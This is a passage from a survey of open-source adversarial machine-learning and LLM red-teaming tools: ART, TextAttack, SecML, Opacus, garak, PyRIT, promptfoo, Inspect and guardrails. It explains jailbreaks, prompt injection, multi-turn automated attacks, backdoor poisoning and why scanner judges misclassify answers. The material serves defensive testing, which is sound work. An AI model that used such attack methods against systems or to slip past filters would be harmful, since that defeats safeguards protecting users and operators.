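The interface conveniently hides the framework, but it also hides differences between an attack in ART and the published attack of the same name. Nicolae and colleagues point out several. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack originally used an optimisation method called Adam. CleverHans follows the original, whereas ART 1.0 uses gradient descent with a line search and simplifies another step. ART's ℓ∞ version differs even more, as it needs less computation and, unlike the original, always stays within the budget. These choices are reasonable, but two people who both report a "Carlini–Wagner" result may have run different programs, a problem CleverHans was meant to solve.

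ART leaves it to the user to express the attack budget in the same units as the images. Many people write a budget of 8 brightness steps as 8/255, which is correct for pixels that run from 0 to 1. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 instead, 8/255 is only about 0.03 of a brightness step. PGD still runs as usual but hardly changes the images, so the model looks almost perfectly robust.

Preprocessing can cause a similar error that is harder to notice. Many image models first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the engineer does this before calling ART, a change of 8/255 in the processed image corresponds to only 2/255 in the original, a quarter of the intended limit. The `preprocessing` setting prevents this by having the estimator do the subtraction and division itself, so that ε applies to the original image.

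The user also has to choose the threat model, the attack, its budget and the number of steps. A wrapper cannot determine whether attackers are more likely to use stickers or to alter pixels.

Torchattacks offers a simpler interface for people who use only PyTorch. It takes the model directly, without an estimator, and requires pixel values between 0 and 1. Its PGD attack defaults to a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. A first test therefore takes very little code, but users can easily forget to check whether ten steps are enough. A model that expects preprocessed images also needs the preprocessing built into it; otherwise the units will be wrong.

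### Text, malware and graphs

Words come in whole units, so an attacker can't shift one by 8/255. *TextAttack* (2020) therefore treats an attack on a language classifier as a search through possible edits, and divides it into four parts:

| Part | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Whether the attack has succeeded | The predicted class has changed |
| Transformation | Which edits to try | Replace a word with a similar one |
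| Constraints | Which edits are acceptable | Same part of speech, correct grammar, similar meaning |
| Search method | In what order to try them | Start with the words that matter most to the model |

To attack a film-review classifier, the program might remove each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence falls. If removing "dull" lowers it most, the program tries replacements for "dull", discards those that break a constraint, and keeps the one that reduces confidence the most. It then repeats this with the next most important word until the classification changes.

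TextAttack divides an attack into four parts, so a researcher can keep three fixed and change the fourth to find out why one attack beats another. A new attack may succeed more often because it searches better, or only because its constraints allow clumsier sentences. QData, the University of Virginia group behind the library, recommends it for such comparisons. Constraints are a rough substitute for a human reader, since a sentence can pass a grammar check and a similarity test and yet mean something different from the original.

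Attacks on malware classifiers are more constrained than attacks on image classifiers because the altered program has to keep working. A general image attack would be useless, since changing arbitrary bytes usually breaks a program. *secml-malware* (2021) describes a library for testing classifiers of Windows malware with both white-box and black-box attacks. The library was small at the time, with almost 70 stars on GitHub and about 100 downloads a month.

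*DeepRobust* (2020) presents a PyTorch library for researchers that covers images and graphs. A graph is a network of linked items, such as accounts that follow one another, and the model classifies the items partly by their links. An attacker adds or removes a few links, and the budget limits how many. Researchers often train such a model on the same graph that contains the items to classify, so changing links before training is a poisoning attack. Poisoning therefore arises more naturally with graphs than with images.

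### SecML and curves of accuracy

Biggio, who had worked on AdversariaLib, and other researchers at the University of Cagliari later built SecML (Melis, Demontis et al., 2019). The library attacks support vector machines and random forests as well as neural networks, and it includes poisoning attacks. Its main output is a *security evaluation curve*, which plots accuracy against the strength of the attack, ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. A customer who sees only "50% at ε = 8" can't tell whether the model collapses at ε = 9. If accuracy stays high even when ε is enormous, the attack has failed, because no classifier could withstand a working attack of that strength.

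SecML separates an attack's objective from the method that searches for a solution. A user can turn a white-box attack into a black-box one by replacing a search that uses gradients with one that doesn't. SecML can also record the loss at every step, including for attacks from CleverHans. If the loss is still falling when the attack stops, the attack needed more steps.

Melis and colleagues demonstrated this by trying to make a standard image classifier label one photograph of a racing car as a tiger. They ran three attacks for 50 steps each. Two could alter the whole picture, and the third could change only the licence plate, but by any amount. All three succeeded, and an explanation method showed that the pixels around the plate had most influenced the third result. We can't tell from one image how often such attacks work, but the example shows how a user can inspect an attack.

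SecML-Torch is a related library for PyTorch only. According to PyPI's *SecML-Torch* page, it has its own versions of three evasion attacks, PGD, FMN and DDN, and includes others from Foolbox and a collection called Adversarial Library. It can also combine several attacks and keep the worst result for each image. The example on the page gives accuracy at one budget, so a user who wanted a curve from PGD would repeat the test at several budgets. FMN and DDN look for the smallest successful change, as Foolbox does, so one run of either is enough for the whole curve.

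### Private training and measuring leakage

Opacus, from Meta, and TensorFlow Privacy, from Google, protect training records instead of testing for evasion. Both implement DP-SGD. In each training step, the algorithm computes

g = (1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise),

where gᵢ is the change that record i alone would ask for, B is the number of records in the batch and C is a cap. The second factor shrinks any gᵢ longer than C, and the amount of noise grows with C.

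Differentially private training needs a special library because ordinary training code combines the records' gradients before anyone can cap them individually. With Opacus, the user passes in a PyTorch model, its optimiser and its data loader, gets private versions back and trains as usual. TensorFlow Privacy supplies private versions of TensorFlow's optimisers. Both libraries calculate the resulting privacy guarantee, the other quantity called ε. Some models need changes first. For example, Opacus doesn't accept batch normalisation, a common component of image models, because it mixes information between records.

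A developer can run ART's membership inference attacks to measure how much a trained model reveals about its training data. IBM Research tried this on a random forest trained on the Adult dataset and tested two defences. The first was differentially private training with IBM's own library, Diffprivlib, because DP-SGD requires gradients and a random forest doesn't learn by them. The second was anonymising the training data. Both made the attacks less successful. Under the stronger settings, the model's test accuracy was 79% with private training and 81% with anonymisation, which IBM Research describes as a minimal loss. The tests covered one model and one dataset, and IBM was presenting its own tools.

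A failed membership attack doesn't prove that a model is private, because a better attack might succeed. A careful developer would want both the attack test, which shows that a model leaks at least a certain amount, and private training, which guarantees a limit on how much it can leak. ART later added a different kind of measurement in version 1.14, a metric of membership risk called SHAPr, according to a copy of the release notes kept by Safety, a company that scans Python packages.

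### The toolboxes compared

| Tool and origin | Models | Attacks | Defences | Frameworks | Version described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans (Google Brain, Penn State and others, 2016) | Neural networks, mainly for images | Evasion | Adversarial training | TensorFlow | 2.1.0 |
| Foolbox (Tübingen, 2017) | Neural networks, mainly for images | Evasion | None | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, Theano, Lasagne, MXNet | 2017 paper |
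| ART (IBM, 2018; now Linux Foundation) | Neural networks, decision trees and others; images, tables, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, privacy | Adversarial training, input filtering, detection and others | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | 1.20.1 (July 2025) |
| SecML (Cagliari, 2019) | Support vector machines, random forests, neural networks | Evasion, poisoning | Few; explanation methods | scikit-learn, PyTorch | 2019 paper |
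| SecML-Torch (Cagliari) | Neural networks | Evasion, poisoning | None listed | PyTorch | 1.4 |
| TextAttack (Virginia, 2020) | Text classifiers | Evasion | Adversarial training, extra training data | Any, through a wrapper | 2020 paper |
| Torchattacks (Hoki Kim, 2020) | Image classifiers | Evasion | None | PyTorch | Online documentation |
| DeepRobust (Michigan State, 2020) | Image and graph models | Evasion, poisoning | For images and graphs | PyTorch | 2020 paper |
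| Opacus (Meta, 2020) | Neural networks | None | Private training | PyTorch | 1.x |
| TensorFlow Privacy (Google, 2019) | Neural networks | Membership inference | Private training | TensorFlow | 0.x |

ART 1.20.1 was still the latest version in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, and SecML-Torch is at version 1.4 on PyPI. Rows based on a paper describe the software as it was at the time of that paper, and later releases may support other frameworks. SecML, for example, has since reached at least version 0.15, the version used for secml's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* tutorial.

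ART's documentation index still lists TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, but NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that this release removed support for both frameworks, along with the attacks that existed only for them. An engineer with an old TensorFlow 1 model would therefore need an older version of ART.

### What the toolboxes cover thinly

Most of the table covers evasion. ART 1.0 listed 17 attacks, all of them evasion, and had one method for filtering out poisoned data. ART's current documentation index has 56 entries for evasion, though several are the same attack written for different frameworks. SecML-Torch has two kinds of poisoning: label flipping, which gives some training records the wrong label, and BadNets-type backdoors. ART is the only toolbox in the table that covers extraction.

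Part of the reason is probably practical. An evasion test needs a finished model and some test images, which are easy to put in a wrapper. To test for backdoors, the road-sign engineer would have to plant one in the training data, retrain the model, and measure its ordinary accuracy and how often the backdoor works. If training takes a day, trying ten amounts of poisoned data takes ten days. An engineer who bought the model from a supplier can't run this test.

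ART 1.0 has one poisoning filter, which looks for backdoors by *activation clustering*. It compares the network's internal responses to all the training images that share a label. The network may classify both a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a patch and a false label as "speed limit", but its internal responses to them differ, so the two kinds of image tend to form separate clusters. The method needs the training data and does little against poisoning that only lowers accuracy.

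There are more evasion defences, but not all of them work. ART includes thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, two ways of processing an image before it reaches the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke both in 2018, so an engineer who picked one from the index would gain very little protection.

Defences against extraction are even simpler. ART lets users add a step that alters the model's outputs, for instance by rounding the scores. An attacker then learns less from each query, but legitimate users also get less precise information about the model's confidence.

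## Which open tools test and protect language models?

ART and the other toolboxes for conventional models compare a model's answer with a correct label. A chatbot's answer has no such label, so NVIDIA, Microsoft and others have built separate tools for language models. The best-known kind is a *scanner*, which sends a model many hostile or awkward prompts and automatically marks each answer as a pass or a failure. Sending the prompts is now fairly easy, but the marking is often wrong.

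### What changes when the input is text

Suppose the road-sign engineer's company also has a chatbot on its website. An attacker might try a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to make the model break its safety rules, or a *prompt injection*, which puts instructions into text the model reads, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the developer's. Both attacks are usually text, so a tester can start by typing them, without access to the model's gradients or other internals.

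Microsoft has a *red team*, a group that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks also need a lot of computation and typically full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give.

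The difficulty comes afterwards, in deciding whether the model has failed. If the chatbot answers a request for malware with a warning and half of a working program, whether that is a failure depends on what its owner allows. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, say that a model without a policy has no failures, and they call recognising when a language model has gone wrong a "severely challenging open problem".

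### How garak and PyRIT work

Derczynski and colleagues wrote garak because people testing image models had ART, while those testing language models depended on code from individual papers. Much of that code needed heavy modification to run on another model. Microsoft (2024) found that Counterfit, its existing tool for conventional models, did not suit generative AI, and released PyRIT. According to SecurityWeek, PyRIT started in 2022 as a set of scripts.

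Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found the same basic design in four scanners. One part supplies prompts, a connector passes them to the target, a judge marks each answer, and the scanner adds up the marks in a report. In outline:

```
for prompt in test_prompts:
    repeat 5 times:
        answer = target(prompt)
        failed = judge(prompt, answer)
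        save(prompt, answer, failed)

failure_rate = number_failed / number_of_answers
```

By default, garak sends each prompt five times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Research papers usually call the last line the "attack success rate".

According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 *probes*, each of which supplies prompts that test for one kind of weakness, such as leaking training data or recommending software packages that don't exist. Optional *buffs* rephrase, translate or encode the prompts before garak sends them. Garak can test a model on the user's own machine, a commercial service or a complete application. The results give the number of acceptable answers and then the total, so 840/840 is a perfect score, though readers used to attack success rates could easily misread it as a complete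 failure.

Most of garak's judges apply fixed rules, and some of these look for particular words in the answer. The judge for invented packages checks whether each recommended package exists in a public index such as PyPI, which is about as objective as such a test can be. For vaguer failures, such as toxic language, garak uses trained classifiers.

A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful as developers train models to resist it, so garak also includes an attack generator. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on conversations in which other models had produced toxic text, then tested it on seven targets. A classifier marked as toxic 1.0% of the responses from GPT-3.5, 2.9% of those from GPT-4 and 26.7% of those from OPT 6.7B, an open model. Garak also saves successful prompts, which users can add to the generator's training data.

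PyRIT relies much more on language models. In a multi-turn attack, one model writes a message, the target answers, and another model judges whether the attack has reached its goal and whether to continue. If the attack continues, the first model uses the answer to write its next message. The judge can give a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5 or a score between 0 and 1, and PyRIT can use another model to assess the judge. Users can edit the attacker's and the judge's instructions. Brokman and colleagues therefore recommend PyRIT to teams that want to write their own tests, and garak to those that want a broad set of ready-made tests.

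PyRIT has become easier to use since that comparison. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page describes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the original Python framework. In *LLMHaxor Update*, Walton (2026), a professional security tester, recalls having to write adapters to connect PyRIT and similar frameworks to real applications, and says editing a short data request is now often enough. But the tester still has to keep the session open, renew access tokens and format messages correctly. If the session expires halfway through a scan of the company's chatbot, the server may return the same error message a thousand times, and a judge that looks for harmful text will count every one as a pass.

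### promptfoo and Inspect

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the open tool promptfoo as driven by configuration, meaning that the developer lists the tests in a text file and promptfoo runs them against the model. This suits a team that wants to repeat the same tests whenever it changes its chatbot. The tests could include ordinary checks as well as attacks, such as whether the chatbot gives the correct warranty period.

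Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a tool for evaluations in general, including tests of what a model or agent can do. Each evaluation combines a dataset, a procedure for getting answers from the model and a scorer, which is close to the design of a scanner. The evaluator chooses what to test, so Inspect is less useful to an engineer who wants a list of known attacks.

| Tool | Owner | Main use | Version |
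|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Broad scan for known weaknesses | 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Attacks that a red team designs itself | 1.2.1 |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | Repeated tests during development | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | General evaluations of models and agents | 0.3.288 (November 2026) |

The details for promptfoo and Inspect come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). All four tools are open source, though promptfoo's free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month.

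### Four scanners, four models

Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on four language models, with about 5,000 prompts in all. Giskard, from a company of the same name, writes some of its prompts to fit a description of the application. Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model produces insecure or malicious code. All four include jailbreaks, and their results for two of the models were as follows:

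| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Failure rate, GPT-4o | Failure rate, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 39% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% | 45% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 7% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% | 10% |

Scanning GPT-4o with garak suggests that most jailbreaks work, while scanning it with Giskard suggests that hardly any do. The scanners also differ in which model they rate as safer, although GPT-4o did better in Giskard's scan by only two prompts.

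Much of the gap between the scanners presumably comes from their prompts, but the judges also made many mistakes. Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 answers by hand to measure these mistakes. In the worst case, garak's judges were wrong 37% of the time about whether an attack had succeeded. The true error rates may well be higher, because the researchers left out all ambiguous answers, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

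Some rule-based judges made crude mistakes. One treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had agreed to write unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon. Judges that use language models made subtler errors. One detected harmful information in an answer but passed it because the answer also included a refusal. Another marked a good refusal as a failure because the scanner had generated an unfounded requirement that the chatbot offer users a way to report problems.

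Brokman and colleagues found the judges in PyRIT and Giskard the most reliable, but some of the figures behind this finding are hard to believe. For example, they give PyRIT a margin of error of 0.01% for jailbreaks on one model, but they labelled only 120 such answers, so a single mistake would be 0.8%. They also conclude that garak's attacks are the most effective because those attacks have the highest success rates. But garak's own judges produced those rates, and a judge that raises too many false alarms makes any attack look effective.

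### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a later study also from Fujitsu, ran 25 categories of garak attack on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. It then compared two sets of marks for the same answers, one from garak's own judges, 82% of which are rule-based, and one from the language model Grok-4.1, which was given one general set of instructions. Any difference in the failure rate could therefore come only from the judges.

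The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The averages hide large differences:

| Attack category | Agreement with the reference: garak's judge | Agreement with the reference: Grok-4.1 |
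|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Instructions hidden in longer text | 89% | 91% |
| Repeating training data | 88% | 79% |

Random verdicts would match the reference about half the time, so agreement of 2% can't come from random mistakes. It suggests that garak's judge and the reference were based on nearly opposite definitions of failure. The judge's rule could be right for the narrow question its programmer had in mind and still mislead a user who reads only the category's name.

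The reference is also a language model, so 89% measures agreement between two models. As a check, the first author labelled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. That is reassuring, though labels from several people who had not designed the study would be better. Erez and colleagues also report that failure rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way in the worst case, where all of a judge's errors go in the same direction.

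In this experiment, a full scan cost between $14 and $15, and using Grok-4.1 to judge every category added $5.25. Replacing only the few worst judges raised agreement from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents. Agreement peaked when Grok-4.1 had replaced 17 judges and then fell slightly, because some of garak's rules worked better than it did. A majority vote of three language models did no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

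Researchers sometimes accept garak's verdicts without checking them. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on 35 garak probes, using garak's verdicts to decide which attacks succeeded. Four of the probes ask for malware, the category in which Erez and colleagues found garak's judge wrong about four times out of five. The two studies may have used different versions of garak, and a judge that is equally wrong about every model could still rank them correctly. But if one kind of model tends to phrase its refusals differently, a rule-based judge may rate the two kinds differently even when they are equally safe.

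### What false alarms do to a failure rate

Let p be the true failure rate, m the share of real failures that the judge misses, and f its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures. The scanner reports

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the company's chatbot gives 1,000 answers during a scan and 20 of them are real failures, so the true failure rate, p, is 2%. The judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. It therefore catches 18 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 answers. The report shows 67 failures, nearly three quarters of which are false alarms. That is a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

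Suppose the engineer improves the chatbot and halves the number of real failures to ten. The reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%, so the engineer may conclude that the work achieved little. False alarms matter most for models that are already fairly safe. The distortion is much smaller for a model with a true failure rate of 60%, which the same judge would report as 56%.

If the engineer knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round:

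p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

This gives the correct 2% when f is 5%, but 0.8% if the engineer mistakenly believes f is 6%. Because such a small mistake about the judge changes the result so much, the correction works only with a good estimate of f, which takes many hand-labelled answers.

For a scan of this size, reading all 67 flagged answers is easier. Garak saves them in a separate file, the hit log. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) notes that garak's web page of results does not let the user inspect individual failures, so the engineer has to open the log. Reading the flagged answers lets the engineer rule out false alarms. To look for failures that garak missed, the engineer would also have to read a sample of the answers that passed.

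### Filters

A *guardrail* is a filter in front of or around a language model that blocks jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks or unsafe answers. Agent Security Index listed 17 guardrails in November 2026. Two open ones come from companies that also publish scanners.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules, called rails, that can check the user's message, steer the conversation and check the answer before the user sees it. One rail could keep the company's chatbot on the topic of road signs, and another could block answers that contain customers' addresses. Meta's LlamaFirewall is mainly for agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. It combines a classifier that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, a language model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and a program that looks for insecure patterns in code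 the agent writes.

Garak can connect to NeMo Guardrails, so the engineer can scan the same model with and without the filter. However, a rule-based judge that checks for familiar refusals may miss the filter's own message and count a blocked attack as successful. Garak's prompts are also mostly fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the filter.

A scan that contains only attacks also doesn't measure how often a filter blocks honest users. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages a week, ten of them attacks. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 100 harmless messages a week. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the attacks could do. It might be for an agent that can issue refunds, but probably not for a chatbot that only repeats public information.

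### What Microsoft's red team still did by hand

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the number and variety of products had made fully manual testing impractical. They say PyRIT greatly changed how the team worked by letting it produce many variations of a prompt, run long conversations automatically and repeat a test often enough to estimate how likely a failure was.

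The team also insists that people remain essential. A language model judged simple matters well, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The team brought in experts for answers that neither its members nor a language model could assess. Models have improved a great deal since then and probably need less help judging these subjects now, but they still struggle with some tasks. For example, Grok-4.1 agreed with the reference only 74% of the time on garak's attacks that use encoded text.

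Other work required knowledge of how people would use a product. The team posed as people in distress in conversations with chatbots, and worked with specialists in psychology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. To test an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. This involved no attack, because the team wanted to know what an ordinary user would see.

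Some of the most serious problems lay outside the language model. In one video-processing application, an outdated component let anyone who uploaded a specially made file reach the company's internal systems. A scanner that sends prompts and reads answers would not have found this. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for garak, which does not examine weaknesses such as poor access controls.

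Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many problems PyRIT found and how many problems people found without it, so their account doesn't show how much the automation contributes. In a statement SecurityWeek quoted at the launch, Microsoft called PyRIT "not a replacement for manual red teaming" and said it points to areas that a professional can investigate.

### More mature software, less mature measurement

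These tools are generally better maintained than the toolboxes for conventional models. Large organisations own them, and new versions appear often. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index listed garak at version 0.17.1 and PyRIT at 1.1.0, and both have had newer releases since. In June 2026, ART's latest version was almost a year old. Garak had about 10,000 stars on GitHub and promptfoo about 27,000. Stars measure attention more than use, but companies are also building on the tools. Microsoft has built PyRIT into its Azure AI Foundry service (*Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025), and NVIDIA includes garak in its own evaluation software.

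These tools are also easier to start using. To test a model on a commercial service, garak needs little more than the model's name and an access key, whereas ART needs a wrapper with several settings. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) teaches the tool to Red Hat's general audience of software developers.

The measurements are less mature. A scanner has no correct labels and no equivalent of the perturbation budget in an ART test. Its failure rate is the share of its developers' chosen prompts that the model fails, so adding a hundred easy prompts lowers the rate without making the model safer. Scores from different versions of garak may not be comparable. Derczynski and colleagues consider it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, and recommend using them to find areas that people should examine.

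A scan is also only part of a proper test. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, divides the work into eight phases, from planning and mapping the system to assessing the impact and fixing the problems. The engineer can start garak with one command, but someone has to decide beforehand what the chatbot must never do.

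## Does the released code run, and for how long is it maintained?

Code released with a security paper usually fails when someone outside the project spends an hour trying to run it, and developers had stopped updating most open toolboxes by the start of 2026. The software can still be useful, because an engineer could fix many of the failures in a few days, and a program can keep working long after its last update.

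### Code from 744 papers

For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues collected 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences, published between 2013 and 2022. They looked for each paper's code and tried to run all of it, which took about eight person-years.

The reviewers followed each repository's readme file. If the code didn't run, they spent at most an hour on setup and repairs before recording a failure. If the code came with a training script but no trained model, they trained one for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. When two reviewers got different outcomes, they used the better one.

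| | Number | Share of papers | Share of released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 744 | 100% | |
| Released code | 298 | 40% | 100% |
| Code ran | 132 | 18% | 44% |
| Code ran and matched the paper | 59 | 8% | 20% |

Later papers say that either 44% or 46% of the code ran. In the original study, Olszewski and colleagues give 44% as the main figure, because 166 of the 298 repositories failed, though they write 42% in one place. The 46% comes from adding up the successes at each conference, which gives 136. But at every conference the successes and failures add up to one more than the number of repositories, so they seem to have counted four repositories twice. The 44% is the better figure, though the difference is unimportant.

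Much of the code that ran didn't produce results to compare with the paper's. Some lacked settings or files, and some was only a demonstration. One paper reported a performance gain, but its program's only output was "DONE!"

Library versions were the most common cause of failure. Many authors hadn't recorded which versions they used, and the current ones didn't work. Repositories from as late as 2022 needed TensorFlow 1, which Python's standard installer no longer supplied. Other repositories lacked files that the program called, or had instructions in the wrong order. One contained more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had commented out the main file, so running it did nothing. Another had excellent instructions but no data, and collecting new data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

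Only 28% of the repositories worked straight away. An engineer rebuilding one of the other methods from its paper would often get stuck, because only 42% of the papers fully described the model's settings.

For someone who wants to attack their own model, these figures understate how useful the code is when only the data is missing. A researcher needs that data to check a paper's results, but the road-sign engineer has other images and needs only the attack. The figures overstate the code's usefulness in other cases, because code that runs on the paper's data may not accept the engineer's model.

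The sample also includes more than attack and defence code. Olszewski and colleagues included any paper that trained its own model, such as one that used machine learning to guess passwords. The repositories were up to ten years old, and presumably more of them ran when they were new.

### Four smaller conferences

Largely the same group repeated the study for four applied security conferences. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covered 2,009 papers on all security topics from 2013 to 2023, including 324 about machine learning.

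| | Machine learning, leading conferences | All topics, applied conferences | Machine learning, applied conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 744 | 2,009 | 324 |
| Released code | 40% | 29% | 36% |
| Share of that code that ran | 44% | 35% | 39% |

The figures are approximate because the paper's repository counts differ slightly between passages. About 11% of the code needed equipment or licences that the researchers didn't have, so not all of the code that didn't run was broken. Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, had code that ran and was designed to reproduce their results.

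Recent papers are more likely to come with code that runs. About 3% of the 2013 papers had code, and fewer than 1% had code that ran. Of the 2023 papers, half had code and 21% had code that ran. The 2023 code was newer when the researchers tested it, so some of the improvement may disappear as its libraries age.

Nearly half of the repositories with complete instructions ran, compared with 20% of those with an empty readme. Authors who write good instructions probably also write better code, so adding a readme to a bad repository wouldn't close the whole gap. The researchers also found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the most recent four years. Code can therefore disappear quite soon after publication, which permanent archives are meant to prevent.

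### Whether artifact evaluation helps

Rani and Rossow cite the 2023 study as evidence that artifact evaluation makes research more reproducible. Its abstract, however, reports "no statistically significant difference" in the availability of code before and after conferences introduced evaluation. Availability is not the same as reproducibility, and the evidence for both claims is weak.

Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with available code before 2020, when USENIX Security began evaluating artifacts, with the share from 2020 onwards. They shuffled the years between the two groups 10,000 times, and chance alone produced a difference this large 6.8% of the time (p = 0.068). The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold or the 0.5% threshold they prefer.

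This means only that they didn't detect an effect. They had only ten years of data, and they pooled four conferences although only USENIX Security evaluated artifacts in that period. They also noticed that artifacts submitted for evaluation ran more often than others, but there were too few to test the difference.

Their 2025 study provides better evidence from ACSAC and WiSec, two of the applied conferences, which had both evaluated artifacts since 2017. At ACSAC, artifacts submitted for evaluation were somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than the rest. At WiSec, the range was from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so the study found no visible effect there.

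Olszewski and colleagues think the evaluation process may explain the difference. ACSAC's evaluators work with authors for about a month, reporting whatever fails and letting them fix it. WiSec's evaluators try the submitted package and announce the outcome. Asking authors to fix their code plausibly improves it, but authors whose code already works may also be more willing to submit it, and the study can't separate the two effects.

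A badge describes an artifact as it was when evaluators checked it. Of 22 artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec with a Results Reproduced badge, about two thirds still ran when the researchers tried them, some after small repairs, and about a quarter failed. For the 2023 study, the group followed the authors' instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX Security had evaluated in 2022, and agreed with the badges on 15. Most disagreements arose because only the evaluators had been given access to something, or because a library had since changed. The Information Sciences Institute's study of 97 badged artifacts concluded that even an artifact that still runs can be hard to adapt.

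### Thirty-five defences

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines defences and measures how they affect one another. The researchers chose 35 papers covering robustness, privacy, fairness, explanation of a model's decisions and proof of ownership. They had to get each defence running before they could combine any of them.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
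| No public code | 11 |
| Code worked only on tabular data, while Landseer uses images | 4 |
| Code failed to run | 6 |
| Reproducible and replicable | 14 |

The researchers use "reproducible" to mean that the original code and data give the published result to within 3%. "Replicable" means that the code also gives consistent results with different data or small changes, which matters more to an engineer. The categories are a little looser than the table suggests, because the researchers counted two defences as replicable even though they couldn't reproduce the original results.

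Sharma and colleagues got 14 of the 20 image defences they tried to work, or 70%, much better than the 44% in the 2023 study. They picked prominent methods, set no one-hour limit, and were willing to update old libraries. They write that about 40% of the papers they examined were replicable, compared with about 20% for Olszewski and colleagues, but the 20% is a share of released code, and the equivalent share of papers is 8%.

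Elsewhere the paper puts the number of defences included in Landseer at 11, not 14, and doesn't explain the difference. Two kinds of adversarial training on its list of methods had working code but a framework that was incompatible with the other tools. These probably account for part of the gap.

Landseer puts each defence in a *container*, a package that holds a program along with its own libraries, so that programs with conflicting requirements can run on one machine. Every container reads its input from a fixed folder and writes its output to another. This solves the problem of conflicting libraries, but many defences needed further work before another program could use their output:

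| Obstacle | Example | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the next program can't use | A detector of unusual training images returned only a list of 0s and 1s | Added a step that deletes the images marked 1 |
| Obsolete language | One method was written for Python 2 | Converted it to Python 3 |
| Different framework | A watermarking method used Keras | Rewrote it for PyTorch |
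| Two jobs in one program | The BadNets code altered images while it trained the model | Made it produce the altered dataset first |
| Outdated graphics-card software | Another watermarking method needed old versions of PyTorch and CUDA | Left it out |

The hardest obstacle is a defence that requires the rest of training to be done in a particular way. Some methods that supposedly prepare a model before training produce a partly trained model, which then needs a particular optimiser and schedule. A container can't fix this, because the restriction is part of the method. If the road-sign engineer already has a training procedure that works, they would have to replace it to use such a defence.

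Every defence with public code could be put into a container, though some took more effort than others. This suggests that fixing poor packaging is easier than fitting a method into someone else's training process.

### Defences that interfere with one another

The road-sign engineer might want to resist stickers, filter out poisoned training images and prove ownership if someone steals the model. Researchers usually test such defences one at a time.

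Landseer divides the work into four stages: before training, during training, after training and in use. It runs every valid combination of the chosen defences, more than 700 in all, and saves time by reusing the first steps that several combinations share. To find out whether a defence t interferes with a set of others, C, it computes

Δ = m(C with t) − m(C without t),

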